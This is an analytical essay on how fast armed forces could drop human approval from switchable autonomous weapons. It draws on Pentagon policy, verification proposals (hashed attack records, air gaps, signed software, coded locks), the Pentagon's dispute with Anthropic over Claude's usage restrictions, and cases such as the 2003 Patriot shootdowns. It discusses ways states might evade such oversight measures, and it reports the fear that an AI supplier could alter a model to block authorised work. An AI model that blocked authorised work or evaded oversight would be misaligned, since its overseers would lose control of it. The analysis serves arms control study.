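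Those six answers may be a good sign, since a team that has found risks has at least looked for them. Most of the teams had taken initial steps to follow the principles, and some projects were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding rules, so the survey does not show whether anyone skipped the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires. The staffing figures are more worrying for anyone who counts on careful review. The Pentagon's responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but had filled only three posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed to address the shortage but had not done so by 22 October.

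A memo Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 shortens some reviews for weapons that shoot down drones. It calls for legal reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memo does not change the rules for using these weapons in operations, and removing an approval step would presumably count as a material change. Still, it shows that an order can cut legal review to days in peacetime for a whole category of weapons.

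Some recent rules speed up the change, but at least one could slow it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon software instruction in force since 8 September requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. AI can take only minutes to write code that removes an approval step, but a person still has to check that code.

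Reorganising people also takes time. Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that it should begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. The team setting it up is also working on a purchasing process that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Although the department is in a hurry, it has allowed itself a year to create a headquarters, with new career fields for robotics specialists. An army could change a setting on drones it already has without this kind of reorganisation, but it might need something similar to use thousands of them well.

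### What a state at war could skip

A state at war can waive its reviews, rewrite its directives and send out drones with half-trained crews. The argument that testing, training and authority would slow the change is therefore weak for delays that exist only because of a rule, but stronger for other delays. If an official cancels a test, the software will still make as many mistakes, and the army will discover them during its first attacks.

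How much this matters depends on how many mistakes the army can tolerate. The earlier calculation about jamming left out attacks on an army's own troops. Let p and q again be the chances that a drone hits a real target with and without approval. Without approval it also hits a friendly vehicle with probability f, while operators never approve such an attack. If losing one friendly vehicle is as bad as destroying k enemy vehicles is good, dropping approval pays when:

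f < (q − p) ÷ k

If q = 0.6 and k = 3, an army facing moderate jamming (p = 0.5) gains from dropping approval only if fewer than about 3 per cent of its drones hit friendly vehicles. It would need about 90 flawless trials to be confident of that. Under heavy jamming (p = 0.3), it can tolerate up to 10 per cent and would need only about 30 flawless trials, which a small team could probably fly within a week. Heavier jamming therefore also reduces the testing an army needs before it drops approval. The calculation again leaves out civilians, and an army that counted them would need better software and more trials.

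The army can also do some of the testing while people still approve every attack. Each time an operator accepts or rejects a proposed target, the army gets some evidence of whether the software chose correctly. If it keeps records of these decisions, it can estimate the software's error rate from ordinary operations, without a special exercise that outsiders might notice. That weakens Gubrud and Altmann's point about concealment, at least for drones already in heavy use. But the records come mostly from places where the radio link still works, while the army would most want the independent mode where it does not. The army can also learn little from them about how an enemy would behave once it knew that no operator was checking the targets. The enemy might put out more decoys, for example.

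Skipping tests lets an army use a weapon sooner, but it may not let the army use it effectively much sooner. An army with cheap drones and no friendly troops nearby might accept poor early results and let its developers correct the software between attacks. If the weapon is a scarce missile, or a swarm that has to destroy the enemy's launchers in one attack, the army may not get a second attempt in which to apply the corrections.

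## The view that weapons can be built so that control is hard to remove unnoticed

Some engineers and arms control specialists argue that how quickly and secretly a state could remove human control depends largely on how it builds its weapons. A government can order that a test or review be waived, but an order cannot put a computer into a drone that was built without one, or alter a record unnoticed if a foreign body already has the means to check it. Some proposals would leave human control easy to remove but expose the change afterwards, while others would slow the change itself.

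### Sealed records of each attack

Public information does not always show what part people played in an attack (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Because inspecting weapons in advance cannot show this, Gubrud and Altmann proposed a way to check attacks afterwards, and Altmann added details in 2024.

In this scheme, the operator's console records the video and other data the operator sees, the operator's commands, and a camera view of the operator's hands on the controls. The state keeps this record, which also identifies the operator and the commander accountable for the attack. Their identity codes might be stored in physical keys that they must look after personally and without which the weapon would not work.

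The console then computes a hash, a short code that a mathematical function derives from a file. A common type is 256 bits long, whether the file is one sentence or an hour of video. Changing one bit of the file changes the hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Finding a second file with the same hash by trial and error would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts, a number with 78 digits.

A device called a "glass box" stores the hash with the time of the command. Its hardware and software are public, so every party knows what it does. A second glass box on the weapon stores the time the weapon fires with a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends its hash and time stamp over the radio link to the weapon's box. A treaty body later collects the codes, either during inspections or through a secure connection. Anyone who stole the codes would learn nothing about the fighting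 from them.

Suppose a larger version of the invented drone fires a missile and flies home. One engagement might go as follows.

| Time | What happens | What the glass boxes store |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:02 | The operator selects a vehicle in the drone's picture | Nothing yet |
| 14:03:19 | The operator gives the command to attack | Console: hash A of the console's record, and the time |
| 14:03:21 | The drone fires | Drone: hash B of the drone's data, and the time |
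| 14:03:22 | The console sends its code to the drone | Drone: a copy of hash A and its time |
| Two weeks later | Inspectors copy the codes from both boxes | No change |
| Nine months later | The treaty body asks the state for the original records | No change |

The treaty body runs the same hash function on the records it receives. If the results match hashes A and B, nobody has altered the records since the attack. The copy of hash A on the drone shows that the drone and the console were in contact. The command came two seconds before the shot, so it could have caused the shot. A shot at 14:03:17 would have come before the command.

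Altmann would delay the check by months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the data no longer helps an enemy. The treaty body could pick attacks at random or follow up suspicions, for instance when a weapon reacted faster than a person could, or a swarm split into more groups than the available operators could control. If it checks a random share s of all attacks, and n of them had no human command, the chance that it examines at least one of those is:

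1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

Checking one attack in a hundred gives about a 10 per cent chance of catching a state that broke the rule ten times, and a 63 per cent chance if the state broke it a hundred times.

### What the records can prove

Matching records are good evidence that a person commanded an attack, but they do not show that the weapon lacks an independent mode, because a mode that nobody has used leaves no trace in them. A state could therefore pass every check for years and still switch off human control at the start of a war.

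The records also don't prove that the operator thought about the target. Someone who approves every picture as it arrives would pass the check, though the video would show how long each decision took. Gubrud and Altmann wanted the treaty to set a stricter standard. The commander would have to hold fire unless they had enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. The operator might also have to take one deliberate action to select the target and another to attack it.

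A hash cannot show that the original record was true. A state could stage footage of an operator, but it would need the footage ready when the console stored the hash, before the state knew which attacks anyone would question. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically. If a state kept no record of an attack, the treaty body would first have to trace the attack to that state. Witnesses might help, and the 2013 proposal would make soldiers and citizens responsible for reporting violations.

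The evidence is weaker for weapons that destroy themselves when they attack, such as the original invented drone, which dives at its target. Altmann proposes that the drone send its data to the control station just before the attack and that the station compute both hashes. Both hashes would then come from the owner's station, and no glass box on the weapon would survive to confirm the timing. If the enemy jams the link during the dive, the record also ends before the drone reaches its target. Altmann accepts that rules for such weapons still need to be devised. The gap is serious because cheap one-way drones are the weapons an army can most easily risk converting without much testing. He considers the added cost negligible compared with that of developing and maintaining remotely operated weapons, but this may not hold for cheap, disposable drones.

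A check nine months later might deter a government that expects to answer for its conduct after the war, but it would do little to reassure an army that fears its rival will switch off human control tonight. Reducing that fear requires making human control slower to switch off.

### Designs that slow the change

Leaving out the onboard computer that could replace the operator would slow the removal of human control. Suppose an army has 10,000 of the cheap drones that rely on the operator's laptop. If fitting a computer takes an hour per drone and 50 technicians each work ten hours a day, the conversion takes 20 days. The army would also have to buy 10,000 computers, which outsiders might notice. But leaving the computers out has a drawback even for an army that wants to keep human control, because a drone without one cannot keep following a target that a person has already chosen if it loses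 its link to the operator.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a House of Lords committee that a treaty should require an "air gap" in human-piloted weapons, a physical separation between any onboard computer and the firing circuits (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The computer could still recognise and track a vehicle, but it could not launch the missile or set off the warhead. Russell thought this would make it impossible, or close to impossible, to make the weapon autonomous just by changing its software.

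Even with an air gap on the drone, software at the control station could send the firing command automatically. The army would gain speed but no resistance to jamming, because the drone would still need its link. Russell also wanted the number of control stations to correspond to the number of human-piloted weapons. An army with 5,000 drones and 40 stations would have difficulty explaining how people could fly them all at once. The comparison is less useful for one-way drones, because one operator may use up several in a day.

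Digital signatures can control who supplies a weapon's software. An authority signs each approved version with a secret key, and a chip in the weapon blocks any version without a valid signature. This stops a unit or workshop from installing an independent mode without approval, but whoever holds the key can still approve one, perhaps as quickly as any other update. A state could also require a signature from a separate safety agency. The change would then take at least as long as persuading that agency.

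Banning updates altogether would be impractical, because somebody has to be able to correct errors in the software. Sauer's *Stepping back from the brink* puts the lowest error rate the software industry can achieve at 0.1 to 0.5 errors per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, a weapon with five million lines would contain 500 to 2,500 errors.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) proposes giving each weapon a secret key, held in tamper-resistant hardware, and registering the matching public key with an authority. The weapon could sign its records with the secret key, and the authority could use the public key to confirm which registered weapon had produced them, though this would not restrain the weapon.

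A more ambitious idea is a chip that enforces human control even against its owner's wishes. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss adding to AI chips a processor that could verify or restrict what the chips do. States might use it to show one another that their drones require a human in the loop. If the processor only verified this, a state could stop the verification and break its commitment at any moment, but a processor that also enforced the requirement could bind the weapon's future behaviour.

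Aarne and Petrie call the military version "quite speculative". It is unclear whether anyone can turn a commitment to human control into a rule that a chip can check, or how to stop an army from swapping the chip for an unrestricted one once a war starts. Other states would also need to confirm that the chip was properly built into the drone without learning too much about the rest of the drone.

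### The comparison with nuclear locks

The United States has used coded locks, called permissive action links, on nuclear weapons since the early 1960s. It introduced them partly out of concern about American weapons stationed in allied countries. The people who handle such a weapon cannot arm it without a code that a higher authority controls. The lock guards against thieves, host-country troops and a crew acting without orders. It does not stop a president who has decided to use the weapon, because the government that owns the weapon also controls the code.

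A similar lock on a drone's independent mode would stop an operator from switching to it with a tap when the radio link begins to fail. It would also make it harder for human control to disappear through many small exceptions that no government had decided on. But the general staff could still release the code, perhaps to the whole force in one message, so the lock might not lengthen the lead time for a decision made at the top.

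Drones are also harder to lock than nuclear weapons. The United States has a few thousand nuclear warheads, guards them closely and has not used one in war since 1945. An army may use thousands of drones in a month, many of them made from commercial parts. If jamming is frequent, commanders will ask for the code often, and headquarters may find it simpler to leave the independent mode unlocked.

### Whether a supplier can act as a lock

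A government that does not lock the controls on its own weapons may still depend on a company that restricts its software. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tested how effective such a restriction is. The Arms Control Association reported that in January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. After Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and began removing its Claude models from military systems.

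On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), by a vote of 2–1 (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude on what it will do. It held that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company might alter the model to block work the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said that the law was concerned with the company's actions rather than its motives.

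The September appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in their defence work. A federal judge in California had ruled that summer that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism. After the appeals ruling, the company said it was considering further review.

A supplier's restriction therefore holds only until the customer finds a replacement. It can delay the customer, and it may make the customer's wishes public, as this dispute did for months. The dispute shows that the Pentagon wanted the restrictions gone, but not that it had removed human control from any weapon. Claude is also a general-purpose model, and an army may get the recognition software on a small drone from a company that sets no such limits. Once a working copy is on board, the supplier may have no way to withdraw it.

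### Foreign keys and jammed links

The Pentagon would not let an American company restrict its software, so a state at war seems very unlikely to let a foreign body hold the keys to its weapons. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in letting one bloc of states design the control processor for another bloc's chips, since deliberate flaws might let the designers restrict those chips in unexpected ways.

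But most of these measures do not need a foreign key holder. The treaty body in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme holds only hashes, which cannot disable anything, and an air gap has no key. A government may also want locks for domestic reasons. Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls the AI systems effectively controls the country. A civilian government could therefore want to keep the keys away from its own generals. That would not reassure a rival, who would have to trust the government's account of how it used the keys. Aarne and Petrie think mutual verification could still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other stops, but a state that is losing a war may no longer care about that response.

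Jamming is the more serious objection, since a weapon that needs a live command is useless once the enemy cuts the link. Zachary Kallenborn made this point in the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), and Sauer calls the ability to operate without the link a key incentive for autonomy. If the need for a live command were built into the weapons' hardware, an army under heavy jamming could not change a setting to regain the hits it was losing, and its enemy would have strong reason to jam harder.

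One reply is that an operator could approve a particular target before launch, and the lock could accept that approval for a limited time, so no live command would be needed. This works for a bridge or a parked launcher, but not for a vehicle that nobody has found yet. A fibre-optic cable can also carry commands when radio is jammed, though it reduces the weapon's range.

Another reply is that giving up the link to the operator creates new weaknesses. Sauer mentions false satellite-navigation signals, which Iran seemingly used in 2011 to hijack an American drone that was navigating by itself. Russell told the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that an enemy with a copy of a weapon's recognition software could print patterns on lampposts that would make the weapon mistake them for tanks and attack them. An operator with a working link would probably reject a lamppost as a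 target. Even so, an army that expects to hunt moving targets under heavy jamming will probably not accept hardware that needs a live command.

### What the law would require

The US Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would write some of these ideas into law. The Arms Control Association reported that the bill would require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic they use to select targets. They would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, a way for people to intervene or end an operation, and adequate monitoring data for the people controlling them. A central repository would track failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

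Such records could help investigators find out why a weapon chose a target. But the Pentagon could not show another government that it had left the records unaltered unless an outside body held hashes of them. A fail-safe for manual control lets a person take over a weapon that is already operating by itself, while a lock on the approval step is meant to stop the weapon from operating that way at all. The committee was not trying to prevent autonomous operation, since it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

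The bill would rely on the Pentagon's testing office to make sure the weapons work as expected, although the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds. In the summer, the Arms Control Association thought it was uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through Congress. The House committee's version was less specific and deferred more to the Pentagon.

International law is moving more slowly. In November 2026, states met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons, but not on whether it should be binding. Before the meeting, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International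 and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

The conference instead gave the experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, Anews reported. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Most countries supported binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

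The conference's president expects the talks to clarify which weapons states can prohibit and which they can only regulate. Switchable weapons complicate that task because the same drone could fall into either group depending on its software. Sauer had earlier suggested that states agree on minimum standards for designing weapons to be controllable, for instance through the interface between operator and weapon, and on rules for how people use it. The standards could include an air gap or a sealed record if states agreed to that.

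A treaty might also include no means of checking compliance. Gubrud and Altmann note that the convention's ban on blinding lasers has none and that states regularly respect it, though they may have more to gain from removing human approval than from using blinding lasers. Altmann suggests that states could voluntarily start keeping sealed records before any treaty exists, to build confidence. A trusted intermediary would hold the hashes and confirm, when asked, that a recording was authentic.

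## What happened in weapons that already have selectable modes

Armed forces have had weapons with selectable modes for decades, and some have changed the mode during a war. These cases are a better test than a hypothetical drone of whether human control could be abandoned overnight, because they show what a force had to do besides change the setting.

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) tried to count such weapons from public sources in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They found 154 military systems whose software at least partly handled finding and choosing targets. In 50 of them a person decided on each attack, while 49 could attack without a person's direct involvement. Most of those 49 protected ships, bases or vehicles from incoming missiles and shells. Their crews could generally choose between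 modes and used the independent one only when an incoming attack left too little time for a person to respond. Another 24 were surveillance systems, nearly all unarmed.

That leaves 31 systems, mostly air defences, whose software helped the operator but might also have been able to attack alone. The count is nine years old and covers types of weapon, not the number in service. But it suggests how hard it is for outsiders to learn what such weapons can do, since two researchers who spent a year on the question could not tell for one system in five.

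### Guns and missiles that defend ships

The Phalanx is an American radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship. Its software lets it fire only at objects that are heading for the ship within a range of speeds, which the crew can adjust. These tests don't identify the object. Guns of this type rarely carry equipment for identification, friend or foe (IFF), which sends an aircraft a radio signal and listens for a coded reply.

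A commander decides when to switch the Phalanx on, and the crew can stop it at any time. Boulanin and Verbruggen assume that such guns normally run with a human on the loop, because they are a ship's last defence. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last three kilometres in ten seconds, so a crew that had to approve each shot would often be too late. Independent fire is therefore the normal use of the Phalanx and the one task it was built for. Its use shows that navies will accept a weapon that fires by itself, but not how quickly they would give up human approval where they relied on it.

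On a ship, the gun can fire at fast attack boats as well as incoming projectiles, while the American land version, the Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen think the main reason for this difference is that mistaken attacks and harm to bystanders are more likely on land.

Aegis, a larger American system, connects a warship's radars, displays and missiles. Its crews can choose how much it does by itself, but the fully automatic mode is only for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The best-known Aegis disaster resulted from a human decision. In July 1988 the crew of USS Vincennes shot down an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655. Aegis had reportedly tracked the airliner correctly and shown the crew that it was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. But the officers, who were under stress and already believed that they faced an attack, mistook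 it for a combat aircraft descending towards them and fired.

In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment had contributed to the error. An approval step offers little protection if the crew is badly prepared or misreads its screens, and a comparison between modes has to allow for this.

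### How Patriot's automatic mode came into use

Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, is the best-documented case of a force changing modes in both directions. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on it for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's semi-automatic mode, with a human in the loop, and its automatic mode, with a human on the loop.

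Patriot's engineers adapted the logic of its automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies there, and a government under nuclear attack would accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one kind of aircraft or missile for another. Hawley's early studies supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, because its software could not handle ambiguous cases. The mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement once it had begun.

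When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. For about seven years, little more than that guidance kept Patriot from firing without a person's approval.

The rule was set aside in the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot operators switched to automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile engagement is too fast and too complicated for a person to approve each step. This is close to what the overnight view predicts, since the independent mode was already installed and the war gave a reason to use it. But the Army had also spent three years preparing, perhaps without thinking of it that way. Starting in 1988, it upgraded Patriot to give it a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles. Without those upgrades,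 switching to automatic would have been of little use against Scuds.

The Army came home very confident in the automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Hawley warned about relying on automation in this way in a 1992 paper, but he says the warning had no effect. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) describes how operators gradually went from controlling a weapon to supervising one over 25 years, while the Army went on training, testing and assigning them much as before.

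### The shootdowns of 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews were running the system largely automatically and had learned to trust its software. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged that this approach would suit heavy missile attacks. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles did any damage. But the coalition also flew some 41,000 sorties over the 30 days, and Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft, killing three aircrew.

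The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the start of the aircraft's descent matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF equipment gave no reply because of a fault its crew did not know about. The Patriot battery was still waiting for some of its communications equipment to arrive from the United States and had no direct link to its battalion headquarters.

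It is unclear how far this was automatic fire. The Ministry of Defence states that the Patriot crew launched the missile. US Central Command also concluded that the crew fired in self-defence and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But Hawley's 2017 account implies that the units were operating in automatic mode. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley's 2007 report puts it at less than ten seconds. The British figure probably deserves more weight, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides.

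Even if the crew did have a minute, their approval was a weak safeguard, because they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

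Commanders responded to the loss of the Tornado by adding an approval step. They kept the batteries in automatic mode and put the launchers on standby, so Patriot could track and select a target but could not fire until somebody made a launcher ready. This let them check each target again before firing. The change was quick and needed no new software.

It failed on 2 April. Radar interference produced a track that looked like a ballistic missile, and the officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. By Hawley's account, the officer only wanted to prepare for a possible engagement. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the order amounted to permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, but the interceptor's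 seeker found a US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor destroyed the aircraft and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The official inquiry described the error a little differently. It found that two batteries had mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. Hawley, however, thought the crews had done what they were trained to do. In his account, the makeshift approval step failed because the person giving the order did not know that the order counted as approval.

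### Why so few mistakes made up so many of the shots

American Patriot units fired at only 11 targets in the whole campaign, and two of them, about 18 per cent, were friendly aircraft. That is about one aircraft for every 20,000 of the 41,000 sorties, but the Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly aircraft sorties to enemy missiles at about 4,000 to one. With so many more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles, a low error rate still produced a large share of mistaken targets, as it did in the less extreme case of the valley with 490 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones.

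Errors this rare are difficult to measure in advance. Testers would need roughly 60,000 flawless trials (about three divided by the error rate) to be confident that Patriot wrongly fired on fewer than one sortie in 20,000, which is more trials than there were coalition flights in the campaign. The Army did have some warning, however. Hawley's 2007 report notes that operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify what it was tracking, but this information did not reach the crews' training or procedures.

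The shootdowns had other causes too. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted form of IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that the coalition's air defence systems shared little information. Better IFF might well have saved the Tornado even in automatic mode. The evidence shows that crews were relying on a mode whose weaknesses they had not learned to recognise, in conditions that exposed those weaknesses, but it does not show that the mode alone caused the deaths.

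### How quickly human control came back

After the loss of the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, barred them from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically authorised the engagement. Like the standby order, this change needed no new software.

| When | How human control changed | How the forces did it | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
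| 1991 | Patriot began to fire automatically at ballistic missiles | Operators selected a mode that had been in the system since 1984 | Crews trained to supervise an automatic weapon |
| Between 22 March and 2 April 2003 | A person had to make a launcher ready before the system could fire | Commanders ordered launchers to standby | A shared understanding of what "ready" would do |
| After 2 April 2003 | The Air Force had to authorise every engagement | It withdrew the units' authority to fire | A way to answer in time when a ballistic missile was coming |
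| From about 2005 | Operators were to have more information and more say in each engagement | The Army changed software, command posts and training | Longer training and more experienced crews |

A force can therefore restore human control about as fast as it can abandon it, at least in principle. The restored control also lasted, since Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still kept authority over any Patriot shot. But ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission, so in Hawley's view the order took Patriot out of the fight. The coalition was lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles. If it had, commanders might have had to choose between returning to automatic fire and leaving their troops undefended.

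Making human control work well took much longer than ordering it. The Defense Science Board said that giving operators more control would require changes to software, displays and training. In 2006 the Army tested new software with a Fire Coordination Center, a command post meant to give the people making engagement decisions a better picture of the airspace. Hawley's laboratory watched the test unit prepare. The crews completed their training events without reaching the required level of performance, and during the test they made much the same mistakes as crews had made in 2003.

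By 2017 the Army had added more oversight to the firing decision and was teaching crews how to question the system's output. But it had not made the training much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they became truly proficient. Similar errors still occurred in tests of new software, especially when a test did not follow its script.

Supervising an automated system is harder than it looks. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley came to doubt that anyone can do this reliably, however good the training. If he is right, an army that moves its operators from "in the loop" to "on the loop" gives up more control than the change in wording suggests.

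The public learned little about these changes at the time. The military took more than 20 months to release the F/A-18 inquiry, according to a *Washington Post* article that the AI Incident Database reprints.

### Sentry guns with a password

The sentry guns that South Korean companies developed for border defence are closer to the weapons that worry critics, because they are meant for use against people. Samsung completed the SGR-A1 in 2006. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, when the gun detected somebody it could reportedly only alert an operator, who then took control, spoke to the person through the gun's audio equipment and decided whether to fire. The gun could also recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. South Korea intended such weapons for the Demilitarized Zone on its border with the North, but never fielded them there because the 1953 armistice forbids weapons in the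 zone. It tried out the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq, and had retired it by 2017.

The Super aEgis II, which the company DODAAM completed in 2010, was originally designed to detect a person, give a spoken warning and fire, all by itself. It can supposedly detect a person up to three kilometres away in daylight. Prospective customers feared that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM then gave the gun three modes, which correspond to a human in, on and out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a separate command to fire.

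DODAAM said that all its customers had set the gun to this mode. They reportedly included Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which used the gun to guard air bases and other important sites. The claim comes from the company, which has an interest in reassuring people, and a customer could change the setting later. The password restrains guards and intruders, like the coded locks on nuclear weapons, but it does not restrain the government that owns the gun, so the Super aEgis II is a switchable weapon for that government.

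Still, human control increased in this case before the weapon had killed anybody by mistake, and the pressure came from buyers rather than a treaty. How long that pressure would last is less clear. Customers reportedly worried that the gun might make mistakes, and it detects people mainly by heat and movement, which cannot distinguish a civilian from a soldier. DODAAM was reportedly developing software to tell friend from enemy by their uniforms. A customer who came to trust that software might no longer see a reason to require the password.

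### Missiles and drones that hunt vehicles

Brimstone, a British missile that aircraft launch at armoured vehicles, could find its own targets before human control was added. In its self-guided mode, the crew gives the missile an area to search and a type of target to look for. The missile scans the area with radar and attacks something that matches, and it can reportedly reject buses, cars and buildings. Nobody approves the particular vehicle it attacks, so the crew has to judge before launch whether civilians or friendly troops are in the area.

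The Dual-Mode Brimstone can also home in on the reflection of a laser, which lets a person select the target by keeping the laser pointed at a chosen vehicle. In terms of the four kinds of change described earlier, adding this control meant adding a sensor. But the missile kept its self-guided mode, and going back to it requires only a different choice before launch. Human control was therefore harder to add than it would be to stop using.

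The Israeli Harop, Harpy NG and Orbiter 1K also have both a mode with a human in the loop and a fully autonomous one. They are loitering weapons, which circle over an area and then dive at a target. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the autonomous mode seems to be only for attacks on air defences, where the weapon homes in on radar signals. Against targets such as armoured vehicles, the operator watches through a camera and can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact.

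Azerbaijan used the Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016, hitting six Armenian military targets, including artillery, air defences and a bus full of volunteers. It reportedly kept a human in the loop, although the Harop also has an independent mode. This is weak evidence of restraint, because the independent mode finds radars by their signals and could not have found a bus. For some of these attacks, Azerbaijan probably had nothing to gain by removing the operator.

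The US Air Force gave up the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, which was in development from 1990 to 2007 and never entered service, partly because it was reportedly reluctant to own a loitering weapon that it could not control at all times. Cost and technical problems also contributed to the cancellation of such programmes.

### How much of this applies to attacks on people and vehicles

Developers had built an independent mode, or a large part of one, into all of these weapons in advance, usually for a narrow task. No army in these cases wrote new software in wartime to remove an approval step its weapons had always needed. The cases are good evidence of how fast a force can select an existing mode or change a permission, but much weaker evidence of how fast it could create a new mode.

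Performance against missiles is also a poor guide to performance against vehicles and people. An incoming missile can be recognised by its speed and path, because few harmless things fly straight at a warship that fast. Recognising a tank is harder, and Boulanin and Verbruggen found that the software's false detections rose significantly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings. Identifying a person as a target is harder still, because it often means distinguishing fighters from civilians and people trying to surrender. Recognition has probably improved since 2017, when machine learning was still experimental in this field, but these differences between the tasks remain.

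Mistakes may also last longer. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) argues that the damage a faulty autonomous system can do depends on the task, the surroundings and the time before a person can correct it. The crew of a Phalanx is on the same ship as the gun and can switch it off. If jamming cuts the link to a drone, nobody can correct it before it attacks or runs out of power. Hundreds of drones with the same software may all make the same mistake before anybody notices it.

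Designers can limit this danger. Published details of Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets fired at tanks, suggest that on an uncrewed vehicle it shuts down if it loses contact with its operator. But an army that wants independent drones because of jamming needs them to keep operating when they lose contact.

Patriot crews also had a stronger reason to switch to automatic than drone operators usually do. They stopped approving each shot against ballistic missiles because they could not do so in time to stop the missile from landing. A drone operator hunting trucks usually has time to look, at least while the radio link works. An army may therefore be less ready to switch attack drones to automatic under light jamming than Patriot crews were to switch in 1991. Under heavy jamming the two cases are more alike, because waiting for approval means not firing at all.

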